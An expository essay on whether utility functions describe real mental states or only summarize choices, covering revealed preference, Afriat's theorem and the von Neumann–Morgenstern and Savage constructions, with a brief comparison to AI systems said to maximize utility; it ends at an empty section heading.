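# Mentalist and behaviorist interpretations of utility, in economics and in AI

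## Utility functions and two ways of reading them

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to options so that the options an agent ranks higher get higher numbers. Economists use utility functions to explain the demand for goods and for insurance, political scientists use them to study voting, and philosophers use them to explain what makes a choice rational. Nearly all of them agree on the mathematics, but they disagree about what the numbers represent. Behaviorists hold that a utility function only summarizes a pattern of choices. Mentalists hold that it describes something real inside the agent, such as how strongly she wants each option, and that this inner state helps cause her choices.

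### Rankings, numbers and lotteries

The basic notion is a preference relation, which ranks options in pairs. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. She is indifferent between them if B ≽ A also holds, and strictly prefers A otherwise. Decision theorists usually require a preference relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, which rules out cycles of strict preference.

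The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveler choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. She ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Any numbers can serve as her utility function if they are higher for the holidays she prefers, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 500. Economists call such a function ordinal because only the order of the numbers carries information.

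Ordinal utilities are not enough for comparing gambles. A fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers represent only order, the top outcome could equally be labeled 10 instead of 5. That change preserves the agent's ranking of the four outcomes, yet it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

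Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got around this by building the gambles into the measurement. A lottery, in their sense, is an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. Offer the traveler a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until she no longer cares which she gets. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. Bangkok then gets

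u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The sum on the right is the lottery's expected utility, which weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. If she had been willing to swap Bangkok for a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been 1/10, only slightly higher than Amsterdam's.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff would have put Bangkok at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up, just as a temperature stays the same in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The numbers therefore show the relative size of the gaps between options but not absolute levels. The traveler may love Cardiff or merely dislike it less than the other two cities, and a second traveler with the same numbers may feel quite differently about all three. Adding the two travelers' utilities together requires further assumptions.

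This assumes that the traveler's attitude to lotteries fits the formula. Representation theorems give the conditions for such a fit. They prove that choices or preferences obey certain axioms exactly when an observer can describe them as maximizing some function. In the simplest case, ordinal utility over a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive. Preferences that a utility function represents must be complete and transitive because the relation "at least as large as" is complete and transitive on numbers. Conversely, if preferences are complete and transitive, we can rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and use the number of each option's place as its utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the corresponding result for expected utility, with two extra axioms about lotteries. An agent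 who satisfies the axioms can be described as maximizing a utility function, but as the philosopher Thoma points out in *Decision Theory*, she may also fit other descriptions, and the theorem alone gives no reason to think that this one captures her actual desires.

### From pleasure to choice

The word "utility" once had a much more definite meaning. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, understood it as pleasure and the absence of pain. Economists of the later nineteenth century adopted this meaning. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one could identify the utility of a commodity with what it adds to a person's happiness, and a decade later Francis Edgeworth also treated utility as a psychological quantity.

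This older reading had several advantages, which Angner and Loewenstein (2006) set out in *Behavioral Economics*. It described deliberation as weighing expected pleasures and pains and choosing the best balance. It gave a reason why preferences should be transitive, since amounts of pleasure are. It also allowed for error, because people can misjudge how much they will enjoy something. And economists thought they had easy access to the evidence. John Cairnes held that economists already know the ultimate causes of behavior from their own consciousness, while physicists need ages of research to discover ultimate causes. In 1938 T. W. Hutchison replied that this head start had produced few reliable predictions.

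There was also no agreed way to measure pleasure. From around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto moved utility theory toward rankings, and John Hicks and Roy Allen did the same in an influential 1934 paper. On their approach preference is the basic notion, and "x has more utility than y for her" means only that she prefers x to y. The ordinalists, as historians call them, did not deny that people have feelings or that feelings move them. Hicks said explicitly that his argument did not count against anyone who had other grounds for believing that satisfaction can be measured. Lionel Robbins, whose 1932 essay defined economics for a generation, left it to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists, to explain why people value what they do.

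This standard story may be too simple. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* presents the doubts of Ivan Moscati, a historian and philosopher of economics. A cardinal scale in the modern sense, like the traveler's, allows differences between utilities to be compared. The classical view was instead that measuring a thing means finding its numerical ratio to a unit. Either way, the shift away from understanding utility as pleasure is clear enough.

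Paul Samuelson wanted to go further than the ordinalists. He argued in 1938 that if utility no longer refers to anything psychological, it explains behavior only in a circle: she chose tea because tea has more utility for her, and tea has more utility for her because she chose it. So he set out to remove what was left of the concept and derive the theory of demand from a consistency condition on purchases alone. This was the beginning of revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, notes that the program set out to get rid of utility and ended up giving economists tools for deriving utility functions from choice data. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers, which came six years after Samuelson's paper, brought back a scale on which the size of the gaps is meaningful, but economists can likewise derive that scale from choices between lotteries, without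 asking anybody how happy they are.

### Behaviorism and mentalism

Mentalists and behaviorists disagree about whether a utility function built from people's choices describes anything other than those choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) gives the definitions that most of the recent literature uses. According to behaviorism, when social scientists write about preferences and beliefs, they are only redescribing people's behavior. According to mentalism, these terms refer to real mental states, which have the same standing as electrons and other things that physicists accept without directly observing them.

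Samuelson's 1970 Nobel lecture illustrates the behaviorist attitude well, though its subject is maximization in general. Samuelson remarked that a ball on an inclined plane rolls as if to minimize a certain integral, and that physicists find this description useful because it helps them make predictions. Nobody concludes that the ball is trying to minimize anything. A behaviorist about preference treats the traveler the same way, reading "she maximizes expected utility" as a compact and useful summary of what she picks.

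Most behaviorists appeal to choice dispositions, meaning what the agent would choose from a given set of options, whether or not she ever faces it. To say that she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok is then to say that she would choose Cardiff in suitable circumstances where both were available. This view is narrower than the psychological behaviorism of John Watson and B. F. Skinner because it applies only to "preference" as a technical term in economics. As Beck observes, an economist who holds it can consistently tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her own mind.

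Mentalism is broader than Bentham's view. A theory on which people maximize their own pleasure seems to make real altruism irrational. According to Thoma, this is one reason most present-day realists about utility identify it with strength of desire or preference. A person can strongly want someone else to be happy without getting any enjoyment from it herself. Mentalists also need not suppose that the traveler has the figure 3/4 in her head. The scales from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 5 describe her equally well, and a mentalist can treat both as idealized descriptions of one state, just as a physicist's model simplifies a real planet.

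Someone can also be a mentalist about preferences but not about utilities. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) describes the behavioristic reading of utilities as one on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. That leaves open what the preferences are. Someone could hold that the traveler really does judge Cardiff better than Bangkok, and that this judgment moves her to book Cardiff, while treating the utility numbers as only a way to represent her ranking.

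The choice of reading affects how plausible the axioms look. If a preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another, many people may have no preference between two more people learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty, in which case completeness fails. If a preference is a choice disposition, completeness holds automatically as long as the agent has to pick one. The readings also differ on agents who break the axioms. Thoma calls those who treat utilities as convenient constructs out of preferences constructivists, and on their view an agent with cyclical preferences has no utility function. On a realist view, she may still want some things more than others, to a definite degree, but fail to act accordingly.

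### Evidence and existence

The term "revealed preference" is now used for two claims that are easily confused, and Dietrich and List's most useful contribution is to distinguish them.

The epistemological thesis is that agents' choice behavior is the only evidence for any theory in economics, so interviews, questionnaires and brain scans do not count.

A theory's ontological commitments are the things that must exist if the theory is true. According to the ontological thesis, the only commitments of an economic theory that we may take at face value are choices and patterns of choice. On this view, the preference relations and utility functions in the theory's equations do not correspond to mental states.

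An economist can answer yes or no to each, which gives four combinations.

| | Preferences are real inner states | Preferences only summarize choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Only choices count as evidence** | Mentalism with a narrow evidence base | Radical behaviorism |
| **Other evidence counts too** | Mentalism with a broad evidence base | Possible, but hard to motivate |

Radical behaviorism accepts both theses, and its best-known recent defenders are the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Dietrich and List reject both and belong at the bottom left. The bottom-right position is odd because, if a theory is only about choices, it is not obvious why anyone should ask shoppers for their reasons. Perhaps an economist could use a questionnaire purely as a cheap way to forecast purchases, so the position is not quite contradictory, but it has little to recommend it.

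People tend to overlook the top left. Suppose two economists study the traveler and both refuse on principle to talk to her. They watch her accept and reject lotteries, and both write down 3/4 for Bangkok. One regards the number as a summary of her choices, while the other regards the choices as evidence of how much she wants to go to Bangkok, and thinks that the wanting partly caused them. They have used the same data, and neither has reasoned about it incorrectly.

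Inference of this kind is common in other fields. Archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence of how people lived, and physicists infer the existence of electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber. Dietrich and List note that the word "revealed" even suggests the mentalist picture, since what behavior reveals would have to be something other than the behavior. As Angner and Loewenstein interpret him, Robbins did not equate preferences with observable choices, but he thought the two were linked closely enough for economists to infer preferences from choices.

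So the epistemological thesis does not imply the ontological one. It is easier to see how the ontological thesis could support the epistemological one. If preferences just are patterns in choice, then choices seem to be all the evidence an economist could need, and Beck reports that people often defend the restriction on evidence this way. Without the ontological thesis, the restriction needs another justification. One could stipulate that economics, unlike psychology, is the discipline that works from choice data. Dietrich and List find this ad hoc but not incoherent. That seems fair, though such a stipulation cannot settle whether people have preferences.

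Behavioral economics, despite its name, mostly belongs on the mentalist side. It tries to give economic theory more psychologically plausible foundations, and Angner and Loewenstein trace its roots to cognitive psychology, which arose in opposition to behaviorism. They quote Eric Wanner, whose foundation funded much of the early work, as saying that the field "should have been called cognitive economics". Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, warns that "behavioral" and "behaviorist" have almost opposite meanings here, because behavioral economists want more psychology in economics and behaviorist economists want none. However, Moscati has also argued that the mechanisms in many behavioral models are too demanding for any real person to carry out, even unconsciously, so these too are best understood as "as-if" models, whatever their advocates believe.

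The same ambiguity arises when someone says that an AI system maximizes a utility function. Suppose two programs book holidays for the traveler. One stores the numbers 0, 3/4 and 1, computes the expected utility of each offer and takes the highest. The other contains a long table with an answer for every offer on a fixed list, and no utilities. If the table's answers are the right ones, both programs make the same bookings. The statement "it maximizes a utility function" is then true of both programs if it describes their behavior, but only of the first if it describes their internal workings. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to change what the system does, because lowering the stored figure for Bangkok can alter many bookings at once, while editing one line of the table alters only one. Whether the stored numbers should be called a mental state is a separate question. Guala,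 in *Preferences*, treats preferences as belief-dependent dispositions that can rest on many kinds of mechanism. On his view, as Moscati summarizes it, the mechanism in a robot or a jellyfish is not psychological, so a mentalist reading is inappropriate there. A functionalist, who counts a state as a preference because of its causal role, has no such reason to treat the robot differently from the traveler.

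## Constructing a utility function from choices, and what the construction proves

Samuelson wanted to rebuild the theory of demand without utility, so he needed a condition on purchases that an economist could check from receipts. In 1938 he proposed the condition now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a buyer takes bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, she has, in the technical sense, revealed a preference for x over y. The weak axiom requires that she never also reveal the opposite preference, so if she buys y on another occasion, x must have been too expensive for her that time.

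The axiom involves only prices, quantities and budgets. According to an advanced textbook that Hands quotes in *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer theory, this approach is appealing because its assumptions concern choices, which economists can observe directly, rather than preferences, which they cannot. Economists were able to recover all of the ordinal theory of demand this way, including its utility functions.

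### The weak and strong axioms

Suppose a buyer purchases bundles of two goods, where (4,1) means four units of the first good and one of the second. When the prices are 1 and 2, she buys (4,1), and when they are 2 and 1, she buys (1,4). She spends 6 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 9. She has therefore never turned down one bundle for the other, so her purchases satisfy the weak axiom.

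Suppose the bundles were swapped, so that she buys (1,4) at prices 1 and 2, and (4,1) at prices 2 and 1. Each purchase costs 9, and each time she could have had the other bundle for 6. If she always wants more of both goods, no utility function fits these purchases. At prices 1 and 2 she could have bought (4,1) and spent the remaining 3 on more of either good, but she chose (1,4), so (1,4) must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, her other purchase implies that (4,1) has the higher utility.

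The assumption that the buyer wants more is essential. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some such assumption, any purchases fit a constant utility function, under which she is indifferent between all bundles and so every choice maximizes it. The claim that she maximizes some utility function is therefore not testable by itself. Adding local non-satiation, the assumption that near every bundle there is another she strictly prefers, is enough to make it testable.

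The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time. With three goods, a buyer can pass that test and still go around in a circle. Suppose she has 2 to spend on each of three occasions:

| Price per pound of coffee, tea, cocoa | She buys | She could also have afforded |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | a pound of coffee | a pound of tea |
| 3, 2, 1 | a pound of tea | a pound of cocoa |
| 1, 3, 2 | a pound of cocoa | a pound of coffee |

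Suppose a shopper buys coffee when she can afford tea but not cocoa, tea when she can afford cocoa but not coffee, and cocoa when she can afford coffee but not tea. She never reverses her choice between any two drinks, but she has revealed a preference for coffee over tea, tea over cocoa and cocoa over coffee, and no utility function can rank the three that way.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cases with the strong axiom, under which no chain of revealed preferences between different bundles, however long, may lead back to its starting point. With this addition, Beck explains, economists could use restrictions on choice to derive every restriction that ordinal utility theory places on demand. Conversely, if a buyer's choices satisfy Samuelson's and Houthakker's conditions, some utility function yields demand with the same properties. The two theories therefore lead to the same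 predictions about demand.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists usually have records of a finite number of purchases, and they want a utility function, not just a proof that one exists. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct one from such records.

His theorem uses a slightly more lenient condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose two goods each have a price of 1, and a buyer with 6 to spend buys (4,2) on Monday and (2,4) on Tuesday. This violates the weak axiom, since she could have afforded either bundle on both days. But she may be indifferent between them, and the utility function a + b, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods, fits both purchases. The generalized axiom permits such ties. It forbids only cycles in which, at some point, the buyer passed over a bundle that was strictly cheaper than the one she took.

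Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. A function fits if, on each occasion, nothing the buyer could have afforded has higher utility than what she bought. "Concave" means, roughly, that additional units of a good add less and less utility.

It is easy to see that purchases that fit such a function cannot contain a forbidden cycle, because going around the cycle would make the utility of some bundle greater than itself. For the converse, assign two numbers to each purchase t: a utility level uₜ and a positive rate λₜ, which one can think of as the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

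uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of occasion t − amount spent on occasion t).

Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that such numbers exist whenever there is no forbidden cycle. Once we have them, we can define the utility of any bundle x as

U(x) = the smallest, over all occasions t, of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at the prices of occasion t − amount spent on occasion t).

If the buyer could have afforded x on occasion t, the last bracket is zero or negative, so U(x) is at most uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that the bundle she bought has utility exactly uₜ, so nothing else within her budget had higher utility.

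For the buyer who took (4,1) and (1,4), we can set both utility levels to 0 and both rates to 1. The formula then gives

U(a,b) = min{a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 6}.

Both of her bundles get utility 0. Any bundle costing at most 6 at prices 1 and 2 makes the first expression zero or less, and any bundle costing at most 6 at prices 2 and 1 makes the second zero or less, so she could never have afforded a bundle with higher utility than the one she chose.

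Many other functions also fit the two purchases, including the smooth function √a + √b. If we raise the utility level of (1,4) to 1, the inequalities still hold, and we get min{a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 5}, which ranks (1,4) above (4,1). Raising the level of (4,1) instead reverses the ranking. So we cannot even tell from the two purchases which bundle she prefers.

These functions also lead to different forecasts. Suppose the prices become 1 and 3, and she again has 6 to spend. Under min{a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 6}, she should buy six units of the first good and none of the second. Under √a + √b, she should buy 4.5 units of the first and 0.5 of the second. The difference matters because forecasting is one of the main uses of fitted functions. Beck quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel on the usual method, which is to choose a family of utility functions, estimate its parameters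 from observed choices, and infer from the result what people would choose elsewhere. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the choice of family. A mentalist can defend that choice as a hypothesis about people's tastes, whereas a behaviorist has to treat it as a guess about how the pattern of choices continues.

Some features of the constructed function carry no information about the buyer. Any finite set of purchases that fits a locally non-satiated preference relation also fits a concave utility function. Afriat's method would therefore produce a concave function that fit the buyer's receipts perfectly even if her actual tastes were not concave. An economist would be wrong to conclude from this that extra helpings mattered less and less to her, because the concavity comes from the method.

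By the theorem, the axiom is both necessary and sufficient, so data that pass it cannot fail any further test of the same kind of rationality. Andrews (2026) emphasizes this in *Revealed Rationality* while proposing consistency tests for AI systems. When data fail, economists can measure by how much, using an index that Afriat introduced in 1973. They multiply the buyer's budget by some factor when counting what else she could have afforded, and the index is the largest factor, up to 1, at which the cycles disappear. The buyer with the swapped bundles spent 9 when the alternative cost 6, so her index is 6/9, or about 0.67, while a consistent buyer scores 1. Andrews notes that common interpretations of this index are disputed. Dziewulski and colleagues report that even a true utility maximizer can violate the generalized axiom if all goods come only in whole units. Presumably this is because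 she may have money left over that she cannot spend on anything she wants.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction

Choices between lotteries allow a much more precise measurement of utility. The method comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their construction uses only an individual's ranking of lotteries, although they trace the problems they discuss to attempts to describe exactly how an individual tries to obtain the most utility, which sounds like a question about the individual's mind. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes their hypothesis as formally identical to Daniel Bernoulli's from the eighteenth century, with a somewhat different interpretation. Bernoulli used the utility of money to evaluate gambles, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility from preferences between gambles.

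The axioms require the agent's ranking of lotteries to be complete and transitive, as before, and add two more conditions.

- Continuity: if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good, for her, as Bangkok.
- Independence: she ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M if and only if she ranks "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as high as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any third lottery N and any p above zero.

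We also assume that the traveler cares only about the final probabilities, so she is indifferent between a lottery whose prize is another lottery and a single lottery with the same overall chances. Given these assumptions, we can construct her utility function as follows.

1. As before, assign 1 to Cardiff and 0 to Amsterdam, and consider the lotteries that yield Cardiff with some probability q and Amsterdam otherwise. By independence, she prefers those with a higher q.
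2. Bangkok's utility is the q at which she is indifferent between such a lottery and Bangkok for certain, which for her was 3/4. Continuity guarantees that there is such a q, and step 1 guarantees that there is only one.
3. Take any lottery over the three cities and replace Bangkok, wherever it occurs, with the lottery from step 2. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good for her as the old one.
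4. The new lottery can end only in Cardiff or Amsterdam. Its overall chance of Cardiff is the sum of each original outcome's probability times that outcome's utility, which is the expected utility of the original lottery.
5. Since she prefers a higher chance of Cardiff, she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility.

For example, a lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam has expected utility 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.375. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of Cardiff and a 60 percent chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 0.4, so the theory predicts that she prefers the second, even if nobody has ever offered her either. One measurement yields predictions about every lottery over the three cities, which makes this theory much more demanding than ordinal utility theory.

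The function is also unique except for its scale and zero point. Let v be any other function whose expected value reproduces her ranking. She is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery from step 2, so v(Bangkok) must equal 3/4 × v(Cardiff) + 1/4 × v(Amsterdam). Once we choose values for the two ends of the scale, every value between them is fixed.

This uniqueness holds only for functions that represent preferences through their expected value. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* stresses that these utilities are cardinal only because they are a linear transformation of the probabilities in the lotteries, and not in any other context. The utility gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. That ratio determines which odds she accepts, but it doesn't establish that she would be three times as disappointed to get Bangkok instead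 of Amsterdam as to get Cardiff instead of Bangkok.

All of this depends on the axioms, and people often violate independence. Maurice Allais devised the best-known case. Many people would rather have 1 million for certain than a lottery with an 89 percent chance of 1 million, a 10 percent chance of 5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10 percent chance of 5 million than an 11 percent chance of 1 million. If they were maximizing expected utility, the first preference would imply that

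0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(0),

and the second would imply the reverse. So no utility function fits both. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people reliably make choices of this kind. For anyone who does, the construction fails at step 3, where we relied on independence to swap one prize for another.

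### Savage's theorem

The traveler's lotteries came with stated probabilities, but most decisions do not. Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. If she moves, she will live on a boat, with or without storm damage, and if she stays in her home town, her life will go on as usual. In 1954, Leonard Savage described such decisions with states (the boat is seaworthy or it isn't), outcomes, and acts that yield an outcome in each state. He derived both a utility function and a probability for every event from the agent's preferences between acts.

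The probabilities come from bets. We can offer her a choice between a prize if the boat is seaworthy and the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the bet on the boat, she is treating "seaworthy" as more likely than "heads". To get a number, we can toss the coin ten times, which can produce 1,024 sequences, and suppose she treats them all as equally likely. If she is indifferent between a prize if the boat is seaworthy and the same prize if the tosses match one of 768 listed sequences, her probability that the boat is seaworthy is 768/1,024, or 3/4. With finer and finer comparisons we can find her probability for any event, and we can then measure her utilities in much the same way as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

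Savage's axioms are strong because they require a person to rank all possible acts, including very strange ones. Andrews points out that nobody observes such a ranking in finite data. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a counterpart for finite sets of investment choices. Their condition on prices and purchases holds exactly when the choices can be explained as maximizing expected utility, given some beliefs and some concave utility function for money.

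The theorem also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If this assumption is false, the theorem can assign the wrong beliefs. Suppose the would-be boat dweller thinks the boat is equally likely to leak or not, but money is worth twice as much to her if it leaks, because she will have to pay for repairs. A pound that she receives only if the boat leaks has an expected utility of 1/2 × 2 = 1, and a pound that she receives only if it doesn't has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. For small sums, she will therefore bet like someone who values money equally in both cases but thinks the probability of a leak is 2/3. Savage's method would assign her that probability, although she believes it is 1/2. Meacham and Weisberg note that real people arguably do have utilities that depend on the state, in which case the standard theorems cannot represent them correctly.

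### Two gamblers

The boat dweller's bets fit two accounts of what goes on in her mind. Choices can fit two accounts even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Stan face only gambles in which they win x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Ruth ranks them by p√x and Stan by p²x. Since p²x is the square of p√x, and neither is ever negative, they rank all of these gambles in the same order. For instance, both are indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 100, although Ruth gives each option a score of 5 and Stan gives each a score of 25.

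But they have different reasons for their choices. Ruth maximizes expected utility, and her utility for money is √x, so each additional pound matters less to her than the one before. Stan values money linearly, so £100 is four times as good for him as £25, but he discounts gains that he might not get, treating an even chance as if it were a one-in-four chance.

Ruth and Stan can choose differently when a gamble has two positive prizes. Suppose each can have either 50 for certain or a gamble that pays 25 or 100 with equal probability. Ruth's expected utility from the gamble is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 10 = 7.5, which is as good for her as a certain 56.25. Stan counts the 25 he is sure to win in full and adds a quarter of the possible extra 75, for a total of 43.75. So Ruth takes the gamble and Stan takes the 50.

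As long as Ruth and Stan faced only the simple gambles, an expected-utility model would have fitted Stan's choices perfectly, and an economist using it would have concluded, wrongly, that he values money less and less as he gets more of it. This should not worry a behaviorist who defines preferences by choice dispositions, because Ruth and Stan were always disposed to choose differently if offered the gamble on 25 or 100, even if nobody ever offered it. The example shows that observed choices do not always determine an agent's dispositions, which behaviorists can accept.

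A third gambler, Vera, presents a more difficult case. She scores any lottery by computing Ruth's expected utility and squaring it. A guaranteed prize of x then gets a score of x, so her scores are in units of money, and she values the gamble on 25 or 100 at 56.25. It seems possible to describe Vera as someone who values money linearly but has a particular aversion to risk, which her formula captures. Yet she and Ruth make the same choice between any two lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result does not rule out this description, because Vera's score is not the expected value of any utility function.

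### From "representable as" to "is"

A theorem can prove that an agent's choices fit the expected-utility formula without proving that the formula describes how she makes them. Meacham and Weisberg offer an analogy: we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it does not follow that the machine is a human teller.

In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Sherlock Holmes starts out as an expected-utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences, by which they mean his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident he knows how, but he acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, and these no longer describe what he wants. One might object that nobody could be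 in this state, since a desire that has no influence on what Holmes does is hardly a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an additional assumption about how desires relate to choices, which the theorem does not supply. I think this reply is logically correct, though the assumption may well be true.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that such an assumption must be either an empirical claim or a definition, and that neither works.

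If the claim that these utilities describe people's desires is empirical, then people's choices should obey the axioms, and the resulting utilities should match their desires. But some people drive three extra miles for slightly cheaper petrol and spend more on the extra fuel than they save. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One can always adjust the utilities to fit such choices, for instance by supposing that people take great pleasure in a bargain, but if utility includes every habit and impulse, it no longer corresponds to what we ordinarily mean by desire. Calling the theory approximately true doesn't help much, because other equally abstract theories approximate people's choices better. The weaker claim, that the theorem's utilities would describe our desires if our preferences did obey the axioms,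 is also hard to support with evidence. We could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, and in some of them we would be using quite different rules.

Alternatively, one can define an agent's utilities as the numbers that the theorem assigns to her. In that case, people who violate the axioms have no utilities, and people who satisfy them maximize expected utility by definition, so there is no point in advising them to do it. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the defined notion has little to do with the desires we were originally interested in. This is a serious problem for philosophers who hope to use the theorem to explain what desires are. It is less of a problem for behaviorist economists, who typically have no such ambition and use "utility" as a technical term, but they have to be careful not to slip back into the ordinary meaning when they interpret their results.

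The same gap arises when philosophers use the theorems to show that people ought to maximize expected utility. According to the overview *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, the theorems matter mainly because they provide the most compelling arguments for that principle, starting from minimal and plausible constraints on preferences. But suppose that, given what Jones wants and believes, drinking the whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility, and he pours it down the sink. Meacham and Weisberg point out that Jones may still satisfy every axiom, as long as his choices fit those of some possible maximizer, perhaps a puritanical one. So the axioms support at most the conclusion that Jones should choose as if he were maximizing some utility function. That conclusion hardly needs the theorem, because it amounts to the premise that his preferences should obey the axioms.

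In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) raises the related problem that representation theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct from preferences match the agent's actual degrees of belief. He would rather start with beliefs that aim at the truth and work from there toward choice.

### Choosing between rival representations

Meacham and Weisberg give a formula for turning an agent's probabilities into something that is no longer a probability at all. Replace each probability p with

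f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

and let certainty count as infinite. A probability of 3/4 becomes 2, a probability of 1/2 becomes 0, and a probability of 1/4 becomes −2/3. These numbers violate all the usual laws of probability. For instance, some are negative, and the values for "heads" and "tails" add up to 0 when they should add up to the value for certainty. But they rank events in the same order as the original probabilities. An agent could have beliefs of these strengths and make exactly the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer, provided she used a different decision rule that compensates for the change.

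The philosopher Lyle Zynda discussed such alternatives in 2000. Meacham and Weisberg read him as proposing that all representations of the same preferences describe the same psychological state, and that only what they have in common is real. It can then be a fact that the agent thinks rain more likely than snow, since every representation agrees on that, but how much more likely she thinks it is depends on the numerical scheme we use. If we treated utility the same way, it would be a fact that the traveler is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, but not that her desire for Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from her desire for Amsterdam to her desire for Cardiff.

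This compromise is attractive because it lets us be realists about something without choosing one representation as the correct one. Meacham and Weisberg object that it gives up too much. To explain why one person assents to something and another doesn't, we need to be able to say that the first is more confident of it. The size of the differences between one person's degrees of belief seems to matter too. You would hardly have to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might have to think a bit longer about whether to stake it on Bush being an alien or on Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that the gap between your degrees of belief is huge in the first case and small in the second, but on Zynda's view there are no facts about the size of the gap.

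A more ambitious realist will say that we can choose between rival representations as scientists choose between theories that fit the same data, by asking which is simpler or explains more. Simplicity does count against the function f, since any decision rule that uses it has to undo the transformation before it can weigh outcomes properly. But I doubt simplicity alone can settle much. Ruth's formula is simpler than Vera's by one squaring operation, but the claim that money has constant value is arguably simpler than the claim that its value diminishes. It's also unclear why the simplest formula should describe what happens in someone's head. Meacham and Weisberg read the evidence as showing that human decision-making is complex and relies on a range of heuristics.

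Explanatory power seems more promising. If each additional pound really does matter less to Ruth, this might also explain a choice that doesn't involve lotteries, such as turning down overtime once she has earned enough. If Vera values money linearly and merely dislikes risk, we would need another explanation for her turning down overtime. Dekel and Lipman (2010) argue in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* that positive economic theory aims at both prediction and understanding. Ruth's and Vera's formulas give the same predictions about lotteries, so any reason to prefer one must come from understanding or from a wider range of evidence. The strictest behaviorists see no reason to prefer either. Dietrich and List attribute to Gul and Pesendorfer the view that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.

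Realists who appeal to explanatory power also have to accept that a rival theory might explain choices better than expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this is already true for human beings. They cite cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses from a reference point and distort the probabilities, and rank-dependent theories, which include rules like Stan's. Both predict people's choices more accurately than expected utility does.

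## The dispute over "mindless economics"

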